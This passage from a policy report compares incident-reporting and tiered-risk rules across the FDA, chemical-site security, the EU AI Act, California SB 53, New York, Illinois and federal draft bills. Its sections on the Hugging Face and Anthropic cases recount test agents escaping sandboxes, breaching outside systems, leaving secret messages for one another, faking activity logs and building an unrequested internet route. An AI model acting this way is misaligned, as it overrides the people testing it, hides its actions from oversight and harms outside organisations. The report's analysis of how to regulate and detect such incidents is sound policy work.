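4. lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software.

Software must meet all four. A program that finds tumours on scans fails the first and remains a device, however clearly it explains itself.

*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) discusses an example from the version of the guidance that the FDA published on 6 January and replaced later that month. The example is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA said it would exercise "enforcement discretion" for such a program, meaning that it would choose not to apply the device rules. The agency didn't claim that the program met the third condition.

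A small change could bring the program back under review, such as predicting a heart attack within the next 24 hours, when a doctor has little time to question the result, or adding genetic data whose relevance to the prediction nobody has established. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the guidance doesn't say how far ahead a program must predict to escape review.

The fourth condition makes the doctor the safeguard. That is reasonable when the doctor can follow the software's reasoning, and much less so when a busy clinic accepts hundreds of scores a week. The FDA does consider how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. But a doctor can't tell from even a clear account of the software's method whether its scores are accurate for patients like the one being treated. Finding out takes a validation study, and the device rules are the usual way to make a company produce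 one.

Gonzalez and Newberger, lawyers who advise device companies, think the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software. Even they ask whether the agency has now "prioritized innovation over patient safety", and they warn that risk scores could harm patients if nobody has validated them properly. The FDA made the January changes without first asking for public comment.

In the EU, the same program would probably be a medical device. If the device law also required an independent assessment, the program would be high-risk under the AI Act and would have to comply with both laws once the Act's high-risk duties begin. In the United States, the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would not cover the program, because training it takes a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations.

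US officials can reverse the exclusion. The FDA can withdraw its enforcement discretion, and the health secretary can, after notice and a comment period, bring an excluded function back under the device rules if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. To use either power, officials would first have to learn that the program was giving bad advice, and its developer didn't have to show them the program before selling it.

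## Systems and incidents that regulators are not told about

Tiered laws mostly rely on companies to report themselves. Officials rarely measure a site's chemicals or a model's training compute, so a company that files nothing can avoid its tier's requirements even when the law plainly covers it. This happened with the fertiliser depot in West, Texas, which the US Department of Homeland Security didn't know about until it exploded.

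### The depot at West, Texas

On 17 April 2013, a fire at the West Fertilizer Company heated a store of ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, and about 30 tons detonated. CSB's *Chemical Safety Board to Vote on Final Report* (2016), a notice from the federal board that investigates chemical accidents, reports 15 dead and more than 260 injured. Twelve of the dead were emergency responders, according to the Texas Farm Bureau, and the blast damaged more than 150 buildings. The depot held 40 to 60 tons of the fertiliser and had more in a railcar that workers hadn't yet unloaded.

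Several public bodies collected information about chemical sites, but no federal agency had the facts that mattered about this one.

| Body | What it collected | What that meant for West |
|---|---|---|
| DHS | Reports from sites with more than a set quantity of ammonium nitrate | It had no report from the depot |
| EPA | Accident plans from sites with chemicals on its own list | It had a plan from the depot, but the plan didn't deal with ammonium nitrate |
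| Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety regulator | No reports of ammonium nitrate | It had no list of such sites to inspect |
| State agencies | Their own records of sites with ammonium nitrate | They didn't have to share the records with federal agencies |

GAO's *Chemical Safety*, published in May 2014, found that at least 1,300 sites in 47 states had reported ammonium nitrate to DHS by August 2013, but nobody knew how many sites had it in total. GAO (2014) also compared DHS's data for Texas with data from two state agencies and recommended that federal agencies and states share more of their data. The federal agencies generally agreed, but pointed out that states are not required to send them data, as PBS reported.

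DHS and the EPA missed the danger for different reasons. Ammonium nitrate was on DHS's list, but the depot never filled in the survey that would have brought it into CFATS and let DHS decide whether it was high-risk. The EPA knew about the depot, but its accident programme lists toxic and flammable chemicals, and ammonium nitrate is dangerous because it is reactive. It feeds a fire with oxygen and can explode when heated or contaminated.

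In 2002, long before the explosion, the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) recommended that the EPA and OSHA add reactive chemicals such as ammonium nitrate to the substances they regulate, according to Insurance Journal (2013). Neither agency did, and the Board has no power to make them. The Board asked again after the West explosion. CSB's *Status Change Summary* records that the EPA left ammonium nitrate out of its January 2017 amendments and planned no immediate action. In February 2023, the EPA told the Board that it intended to evaluate adding the chemical "in a future action", according to CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2023).

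Reporting to DHS might not have prevented the explosion. CFATS dealt with theft and attack, and the depot needed fire precautions, such as keeping the fertiliser away from heat and combustible material, which a review had recommended in 1985. But regulators can't decide whether a site needs stricter rules if they don't know it is there, and they can't ask about a chemical's storage if their form covers only other chemicals.

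### Notifying the European Commission

The EU's counterpart to the DHS survey is a requirement that providers notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ FLOP or of learning that it will. The notice can therefore be due well before release. If a provider doesn't send one, the Commission can still designate the model when it becomes aware of it. But the finished model doesn't show how much compute was used to train it, and the Commission may have only an outsider's estimate.

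The AI Act is less clear about what a provider must do while a model is still in development. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. A company could therefore argue that a model in testing isn't yet in any tier, and that duties such as incident reporting begin with release. However, the notification rule can require a notice about a model that the company has only begun to train, which suggests otherwise.

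Internal use can end this uncertainty, because the Commission's guidelines treat some of it as putting the model on the market. A model used internally to answer customers' complaints would qualify, but one that researchers use only for experiments probably wouldn't, even if it were the developer's most capable model.

### Before release in California

In California, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations. But *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than that number. Suppose a developer plans to use 2 × 10²⁶ operations and an incident occurs after 8 × 10²⁵. The company is already a frontier developer, but it could argue that it has nothing to report because the incident didn't involve a frontier model. California encourages reports about smaller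 models without requiring them.

The transparency report isn't due until the developer deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party for use. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment. A company can therefore use a model internally for a year before publishing anything specific about it.

The internal-use summaries that large frontier developers send to the Office of Emergency Services are the main way for the state to learn about unreleased models, but they have several weaknesses:

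- The summary describes an assessment of risk, so it needn't mention particular accidents.
- The developer may choose any reasonable schedule, whereas in New York and Illinois the authorities must agree to it.
- The law doesn't define "internal use", so a developer might leave out risks that arise only during tests.
- Only staff with a specific need to know may see the summary, and the public can't request a copy. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators made these assessments confidential in late amendments.

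Keeping the summaries confidential is reasonable because they might tell an attacker how to steal a model, but it also prevents researchers from pointing out risks that the developer has overlooked. New York's office may share the summaries with other government bodies. California's law expressly allows officials to share incident reports and employees' reports, but it doesn't mention the summaries.

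California keeps no register of frontier developers, though New York and Illinois plan to. A smaller developer that has released nothing and had no reportable incident may never have contacted the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that favours stricter rules, objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify them. Enforcement would have to start with a press report, a tip from an employee or the Attorney General's own suspicions.

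A large developer that conceals a reportable incident risks a fine of up to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of the minimum revenue for a large developer. If the Attorney General had a one in ten chance of finding out, the expected fine would be at most $100,000. Companies have other reasons to report, including the damage to their reputation if a victim or an employee reveals the incident first, but the fine does little to deter a company that expects nobody to find out.

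### What counts as a critical safety incident

A developer has to report only what the law calls a critical safety incident. California recognises four kinds:

1. somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this "results in death or bodily injury";
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
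4. a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first and third kinds require somebody to be hurt. If a foreign government copied the weights of the most capable model in the world and nobody was injured, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft under this law. The developer might have to report it later if it learned that someone had used the stolen model to injure people.

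The second kind depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The natural reading is that such a risk has materialised only when harm on that scale has occurred, so a cyberattack that a model carried out alone wouldn't qualify if it caused $900 million in damage. A fall in the victim's share price wouldn't count towards the total, because the law excludes lost equity value.

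Only the fourth kind requires no harm, but it excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Without this exception, developers would have to file a report whenever a test for deception worked as intended.

Late amendments narrowed the definition by limiting some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. Part of a wider version remains in the whistleblower chapter, where a theft of weights also counts if it leads to property damage, and the model needn't be a frontier model. But that chapter uses the term only to identify which employees it protects, so it doesn't require developers to report any additional incidents.

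New York and Illinois copied California's narrow list of four kinds of incident, but their officials will hear about those incidents sooner. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the Assembly's version of the RAISE Act amendments, gives developers 72 hours to report from when they know enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened. California gives them 15 days from when they discover it. The Illinois General Assembly chose the same reasonable-belief test as New York, and requires developers to report to the Attorney General as well as the emergency agency.

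The EU's rule has lower thresholds for harm. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The six events in the table are hypothetical. In each one, the model has passed every compute threshold and is on the EU market, and it deceives nobody except where the table mentions deception.

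| Event | Reportable in the three states? | Serious incident under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Spies copy the model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Probably not |
| The model escapes its developer's control and breaks one person's leg | Yes | Yes, if the injury is serious |
| The model hacks a company on its own and does $300 million in damage | No | Probably |
| The same attack does $1.2 billion in damage | Yes | Yes |
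| The model tricks its developer into switching off the monitoring during ordinary work | Yes, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No |
| It does the same in a test designed to see whether it would | No | No |

Only the EU's definition covers the $300 million attack, but it excludes deception that has not yet done any damage, which the states' definition can cover. The EU's Code of Practice narrows the difference for companies that follow it, because they have undertaken to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including the theft of weights, within five days.

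The best argument for a narrow definition is that agents often misbehave in tests, and an emergency office could waste its time on failed experiments. A spokesperson for California's office gave a similar reason, saying the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Injury and damage are also easier to establish than a rise in risk, so it is harder for a developer to argue that an incident doesn't count.

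Officials need a reporting law least when the harm is enormous. If an AI system killed 50 people, the police and the press would soon know, although they might not know that a model was responsible. An incident that nearly caused a disaster may be known only to the developer, and hearing about it is more useful to a regulator, who can still act on the danger. California's legislature gave this as a purpose of its law, finding that reports should help the government respond when dangerous new abilities emerge, but three of the four kinds of incident come too late for that.

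### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. Most of this chronology comes from KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* and Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), in the news site Mission Local. The dates of the attack and of OpenAI's discovery come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

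| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detected irregular activity |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion and stopped it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the breach |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and it said so publicly within days |
| 10 August | A state official told a hearing in the California Assembly that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53 |
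| Late August | METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed |

The victim therefore knew about the attack before the developer understood that it was the cause. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. That doesn't show that OpenAI filed a report under SB 53, and the state's position is that it didn't have to.

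The official was Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services. His conclusion is easy to follow for three of the four kinds of incident. Nobody has reported an injury, which rules out the first and third, or damage near $1 billion, which rules out the second.

The fourth kind is harder to dismiss. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking the logs looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. The law makes an exception only for evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself. OpenAI designed its test to measure how well the models could hack, and turned off their safety filters for that purpose, but didn't design it to find out whether they would forge records. The exception therefore arguably doesn't apply, although KQED writes that the law expressly excludes the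 kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The outcome would then depend on whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and a court could reasonably decide either way. The case for reporting is that the agents found an unknown software flaw, moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet, and used stolen credentials to enter another company's systems. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But the agents were looking for the answers to their test, and their attack fell far short of killing 50 people or destroying $1 billion in property.

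Snow also spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings. It isn't clear how much the state knew about the faked logs on 10 August, or whether it has reconsidered. If the attack was reportable and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, California's deadline was 4 August. Under a 72-hour rule like New York's, which isn't yet in force, the deadline would have been 23 July. A reasonable-belief test might start the period earlier, depending on what OpenAI could have concluded from the activity it noticed in May.

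All of this assumes that at least one of the models was a frontier model. KQED reports that they included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI hadn't released. Both probably took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, judging by their abilities.

EU law is less clear. An intrusion could count as serious harm to property, or as a breach of data-protection rules if the agents obtained personal data. KQED reported in July that it was unclear whether they had taken any customer or partner data. The unreleased model might also fall outside the Act because it was still in development, although the exemption for research doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act doesn't specify whether the exemption applies when agents meant to be tested in isolation reach the real world, as OpenAI's did.

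The public knows what it does about the attack largely because OpenAI chose to disclose it and let investigators in. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the failure. Their report can therefore show much of what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI should have acted sooner. California's Attorney General has announced his own investigation.

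State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Wiener has a stake in the matter, since he wrote both bills and is running for Congress, but OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now also wants a wider law that would address conduct closely resembling the attack. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company asked California in August to require monitoring of models in training and testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information.

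SB 53 requires developers to report an incident after discovering it, but doesn't directly require any developer to monitor its tests. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents, and must follow those frameworks. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so one that never looks at its agents' logs may not discover the incidents it would have to report.

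### The breaches Anthropic disclosed

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes the tests as misconfigured and dates the earliest to April. The public therefore learned of at least one breach about three months after it happened. Anthropic may have discovered it much later, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the company delayed reporting it.

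Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover these breaches either. The first three kinds of incident don't apply, for the same reasons as in the Hugging Face case. Whether the fourth applies depends on how each breach happened. Engadget writes that the models "broke out" of their testing environments, which suggests that they defeated Anthropic's controls. If Anthropic had instead mistakenly left real systems within reach during a test, a model could have attacked them without deceiving anybody at Anthropic. The incident would then fall outside the law because of the developer's mistake, even though the outside organisation suffered the same intrusion.

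An earlier case comes closer to falling under the law's exception for evaluations. KQED describes an April test of Mythos, another Anthropic model, in which a researcher asked an early version to escape from a closed-off system and send a message saying it had. The model did so, and then built a route to the wider internet that the researcher hadn't asked for. The exception would cover any deception in the escape, because the test was designed to elicit an escape. It may also cover the building of the internet route, depending on how broadly one reads "this behavior".

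Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic voluntarily reported any of these incidents to California, because the state's public-records law exempts incident reports. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual account of the incidents it has reviewed, with the details combined and the companies' names removed. Incidents that companies did not have to report, and did not report, may not appear in it.

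### Incidents that someone else reveals

OpenAI and Anthropic published their own accounts of these breaches. But in early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident, in which autonomous agents had hijacked a German website in May, according to Mission Local. OpenAI hadn't disclosed the incident in the three months or more since it happened, and SB 53 didn't require the company to report it.

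The website in the German case was in an EU country, but its location alone doesn't determine whether the EU's reporting rule applied. The incident would also have to cause one of the listed harms, and the Act's duties would have to apply to the model already. What OpenAI knew in May would matter too. None of this is established, so it is too early to conclude that the company broke the rule or that the rule failed to cover the incident.

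When KQED wrote about Hugging Face in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed a model escaping containment. KQED warned that the others might have had such incidents without disclosing them. By September, Meta had also disclosed unauthorised access to outside systems. The number of public disclosures is therefore a poor measure of which company's models are safest, because a company that monitors its tests closely and publishes what it finds will appear to have more accidents than one that does neither.

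Regulators can also learn about incidents from victims. California requires hacked companies to disclose certain data breaches, and members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from frontier developers but only "may" review those from the public. A victim may also see only that somebody has broken in. Hugging Face recognised that an AI agent was probably attacking it, but it was OpenAI that connected the attack to a particular test.

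Employees are better placed to know about these systems and incidents, but SB 53 protects only some of them. San Francisco Public Press reports that amendments in the bill's last weeks limited its whistleblower protections to people in critical safety roles, leaving out thousands of other staff, freelancers and outside partners. Under the statute, protected employees can report to the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the transparency law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

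Those conditions would make it risky to report an incident like the one at Hugging Face. If the attack wasn't reportable, OpenAI's silence about it wouldn't have broken the transparency law, and an employee who reported it would have to show reasonable cause to believe that the attack revealed a danger of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. California's general whistleblower law might still protect an employee who believed that the attack broke another law, such as the one against computer hacking. An engineer who noticed strange entries in a log in May would have had to work out whether either law protected them before calling anyone.

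## Rules that expire, are delayed or are displaced

A developer has to report an incident only while the law that requires the report is in force. Legislators can let a law expire, delay its start or allow another law to displace it. Each of these leaves a gap in coverage unless another rule in force at the time covers the incident.

### The end of CFATS

Congress let CFATS, the chemical security programme, expire in July 2023 without replacing it. About 3,200 high-risk sites no longer had to follow a security plan. DHS could no longer inspect them, order them to fix faults or make other sites report their chemicals.

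GAO described the results in September 2026. CISA, the part of DHS that ran the programme, had been supposed to inspect each high-risk site every two years. Its inspectors found problems such as intrusion alarms that nobody was monitoring and background checks that a site had never finished.

CISA officials and the companies and trade associations that GAO interviewed agreed that the most serious loss was vetting for terrorist ties. When CFATS ended, CISA was continuously checking about 500,000 people who worked at high-risk sites or visited them without an escort. Companies can run background checks on applicants, but only the government can search its terrorist watchlist.

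DHS says the vetting identified 13 people on the watchlist. The programme cost the government about $500,000 a year for eight years, or $4 million, which is roughly $300,000 per match. That excludes what the companies spent, and being on the list doesn't prove that a person is planning an attack. Even so, $4 million is little to pay if just one of the 13 would have helped to release a toxic gas near a city.

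Nobody knows how much less secure the sites have become. CISA told GAO in June 2026 that it had not assessed the effects of ending the programme. GAO wanted to examine the old inspection data itself, but CISA no longer keeps the data in a form GAO considered reliable. CISA finished its last risk assessment of the chemical industry in 2015. Its staff drafted a new one in February 2025, but the draft is on hold while the administration reviews the memorandum that called for it.

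GAO's report doesn't mention any attack on a chemical site since 2023. Such attacks are so rare that three years without one would have been likely with or without CFATS. Many companies may also have kept the fences and guards they had already paid for.

The end of CFATS also left some sites it had excluded with stricter security requirements than sites it had covered. Waterfront chemical sites, which Congress had left to maritime law, still need an approved security plan and vetted workers, while an inland factory with the same chemicals needs neither. The factory with 1,000 pounds of chlorine in the earlier comparison now has no duties under any of the three programmes, like the wastewater plant that CFATS never covered.

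### The voluntary substitute

In place of CFATS, CISA could offer ChemLock, a voluntary programme it had started in 2021 and expanded after the law expired. Any site with dangerous chemicals could ask for a free visit from a security adviser, training for its staff or an exercise in which managers work through an imagined attack.

Then CISA lost most of the people who provided these services. The two divisions that supported chemical security had 214 active staff at the end of September 2024 and 52 a year later, a fall of 76 percent. The second figure excludes employees on leave who were due to resign by the end of 2025. CISA has since cut most of ChemLock's site visits, and former inspectors no longer help individual plants. Companies told GAO they no longer knew whom to call.

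A reduction in CISA's personnel in 2025 caused this decline. The expiry of CFATS didn't cause it directly, since 96 percent of the posts were still filled more than a year later. But the cut did more damage because CFATS had expired. Under CFATS, a site would still have had to follow its security plan even if inspectors came less often, whereas a voluntary visit that CISA can't staff provides no security. CISA also can't use ChemLock to find dangerous sites that don't ask for help, and its officials said they no longer have the means to identify high-risk sites.

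GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to voluntarily have their staff vetted, and ask Congress for the power if necessary. DHS refused, pointing out that the legal framework for vetting had expired with CFATS. GAO agreed that a voluntary scheme would be legally complicated, but said companies couldn't solve the problem without access to the watchlist. CISA had not formally worked out whether its remaining powers would allow such a scheme.

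### The EU's postponed duties

The EU delayed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems before they took effect, so the delay removed no existing protection. The Digital Omnibus gave providers of systems with listed uses, such as hiring and credit, until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, it moved the date by a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

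The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards were late. The Act requires a hiring program to be accurate, for example, but leaves the methods for measuring and documenting accuracy to the standards. Some countries also hadn't yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. If the rules had taken effect on time, regulators would have judged companies by requirements that nobody had explained in detail, and small companies would have had the most trouble interpreting them.

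Under the Commission's original proposal, the duties would have begun a set period after it confirmed that the standards or other guidance were ready, and no later than two fixed dates. The final law keeps only the dates. That gives companies certainty and prevents the Commission from extending the delay by itself, but the duties could now begin before the standards exist. If that looks likely in 2027, companies will have the same argument for another postponement.

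Other rules apply in the meantime. The AI Act has banned a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, since February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models are in force. Product-safety, data-protection and anti-discrimination law still apply, so an employer whose software rejects older applicants because of their age can lose in court. But until December 2027, the software's maker doesn't have to check the training data for this bias before selling the program, or build in the logs that would help an applicant prove it.

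### Who can act in the United States

No federal statute requires developers to assess the catastrophic risks of frontier models. The binding duties come from the states. So far only California's are in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027.

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws without passing an AI law of its own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the order directed the Justice Department to form a team to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the government considered "onerous".

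An executive order can't repeal a state law. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, but that takes a statute or an agency rule authorized by one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has raised this objection at each step, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a draft policy statement arguing that existing federal regulation already displaces laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC says the FTC has no such power. The question remains open because Colorado replaced its law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

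Federal oversight of the models themselves is mostly voluntary. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington policy institute CSIS, traces how it developed in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software flaws by itself, and the White House considered requiring government review before release. The executive order it issued in June only set up a framework for companies to give the government early access voluntarily. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release.

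CSIS reports that the government also used compulsion on 12 June, when it issued an export-control directive that blocked people who aren't US citizens from using the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable. Existing federal powers are poorly suited to such decisions. LawAI objects to the use of powers that are legally doubtful, weren't designed for frontier AI and give the affected company no due process, and it wants Congress to legislate soon.

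On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. The next day, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, an inquiry separate from the draft statement on state laws. The FTC enforces general rules against unfair and deceptive business practices. It might use them against a company that misled its customers about safety, but they don't require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities.

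### Floors and ceilings

A federal statute could preempt the state laws by setting either a minimum standard (a floor) or a maximum (a ceiling). A floor overrides only state rules weaker than the federal one, while a ceiling also overrides stricter ones.

Let S be the strictness of a state's duty and F the strictness of the federal duty on the same subject. A developer then owes

**max(S, F) under a floor, and F under a ceiling.**

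Suppose a federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. If the federal law set a floor, developers covered by New York's law would still have 72 hours, but if it set a ceiling, they would have 15 days.

The difference between a floor and a ceiling matters most before the federal duty begins, when F is zero. During that period, a floor leaves the state's duty in force, but a ceiling that takes effect at once displaces it, so developers have no duty on that subject.

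### The drafts in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have written the main proposals. On 4 June 2026, they released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. This report takes its details of the draft from Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). They then split up the draft and moved its rules for frontier models into a separate bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced in July. On 19 November, Trahan published the outline of a rewrite.

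| | Great American AI Act, June draft | FRONTIER Act, July text | Trahan's rewrite, November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has the heavier duties** | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | "Large" developers: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, both over three years. "Very large" developers: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Full text not published |
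| **Main duties** | Safety framework, disclosure of risks before release, licensed auditors every six months | All frontier developers: transparency and incident reports. Large: framework, yearly audit, registration, internal-use summaries. Very large: review by a licensed body at least every six months | Wider incident reporting, with disclosure and audits where AI systems help to build new models |
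| **Highest ordinary fine** | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day | Not published |
| **Effect on state law** | Ceiling on rules about how developers build models | Ceiling on rules about risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | Floor |
| **Expiry** | Duties and ceiling both end after three years unless Congress renews them | None | Not published |

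Both texts leave states free to regulate how people use AI. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports criticism of a three-year limit in the FRONTIER Act, but that limit comes from the June draft.

None of this was law at the start of December 2026. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the pieces of the package might reach a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January has to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes.

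A rival bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require the Energy Department to test every model above a compute threshold before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

### Who would gain and lose duties under the July bill

The FRONTIER Act uses the states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations but adds AI spending to the size test, so it would classify some companies differently. The hypothetical laboratory that opens in January 2027 doesn't count as large in California until 2030, two years after it releases its first model. Under the Act, it would qualify during 2028, once its sales had passed $50 million. But a company with $600 million in revenue last year and $800 million in AI spending over three years would count as large in all three states but not under the Act, so it would no longer have to publish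 a framework.

The bill's list of reportable incidents is broader than the states'. It includes any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, even if nobody is hurt. Spies copying a model would therefore trigger a report within 72 hours. The attack on Hugging Face would probably count as a loss of control, because the exception for tests applies only to deception. The bill's fines also cover smaller frontier developers, which the states' fines do not.

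Two further provisions go beyond any of the state laws. The licensed bodies that review very large developers would judge whether a framework is adequate, instead of only checking that the company follows it. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding of danger.

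Officials could raise the bill's compute threshold but never lower it. The bill directs them to account for better training methods, which reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model. If models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations became dangerous, only Congress could extend the bill's rules to them.

### A year without a framework rule

The July bill's ceiling has no start date of its own, so it would take effect when the President signed the bill. Many of the federal duties would begin later. Suppose Congress passed this text and the President signed it on 1 March 2027:

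| Duty | State law the day before | Federal duty begins |
|---|---|---|
| Report on each new frontier model | In force in California, New York and Illinois | 1 March 2027 |
| Report of an immediate danger to life, within 24 hours | In force in all three | 1 March 2027 |
| Other incident reports | In force in all three | When the Commerce Department opens a reporting channel, due by 28 August 2027 |
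| Safety framework for large developers | In force in California and New York, 2028 in Illinois | 1 March 2028 |
| Registration of large developers | In force in New York and Illinois | 1 March 2028 |
| Yearly audit of large developers | 2028 in Illinois | 1 March 2028 |
| Review of very large developers by a licensed body | None | One year after Commerce licenses the first body able to take on the work |

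For a year, no law would require any company to write a safety framework or follow one it had already published. For up to six months, a developer whose model had been stolen wouldn't have to tell a regulator unless lives were in immediate danger. The Commerce Secretary could already suspend a model during those months, but might not hear about an incident that would justify doing so.

Most large developers wrote their frameworks for California and would probably leave them online. States could still apply general laws, such as those against misleading the public. The practical loss might therefore be small at companies that take their frameworks seriously, but larger at a company that wanted to drop an expensive precaution.

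A court might also read the ceiling more narrowly. The clause bars states from enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations", and a state could argue that duties already in force aren't new. But the sponsors' intention is clear, because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the clause targets.

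Part of the gap would be permanent, because the ceiling on state incident-reporting rules would cover any AI model and any developer, while the federal duty to report would cover only frontier models. If someone stole Model A, which was trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, federal law would not require its developer to report the theft, and no state could require it either.

The June draft handles expiry better because its duties and its ceiling on state law would end together, so states could enforce their own laws again if Congress failed to renew the federal ones. Under the July bill, the ceiling would remain even if the Commerce Department lost most of the staff meant to enforce the duties, as CISA did. State attorneys general could do some of the enforcement, since the bill lets them request incident reports and sue companies that break the reporting rules.

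### How California would accept a federal rule

SB 53 already provides a way to hand incident reporting over to the federal government without a gap. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to or stricter than the state's. The federal document doesn't have to require reports to California, but it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

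A developer can then tell the Office that it intends to follow the federal standard. As long as it follows that standard, it also complies with California's reporting rules. Breaking the standard also violates SB 53, so a large developer still risks the state's fine. The Office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

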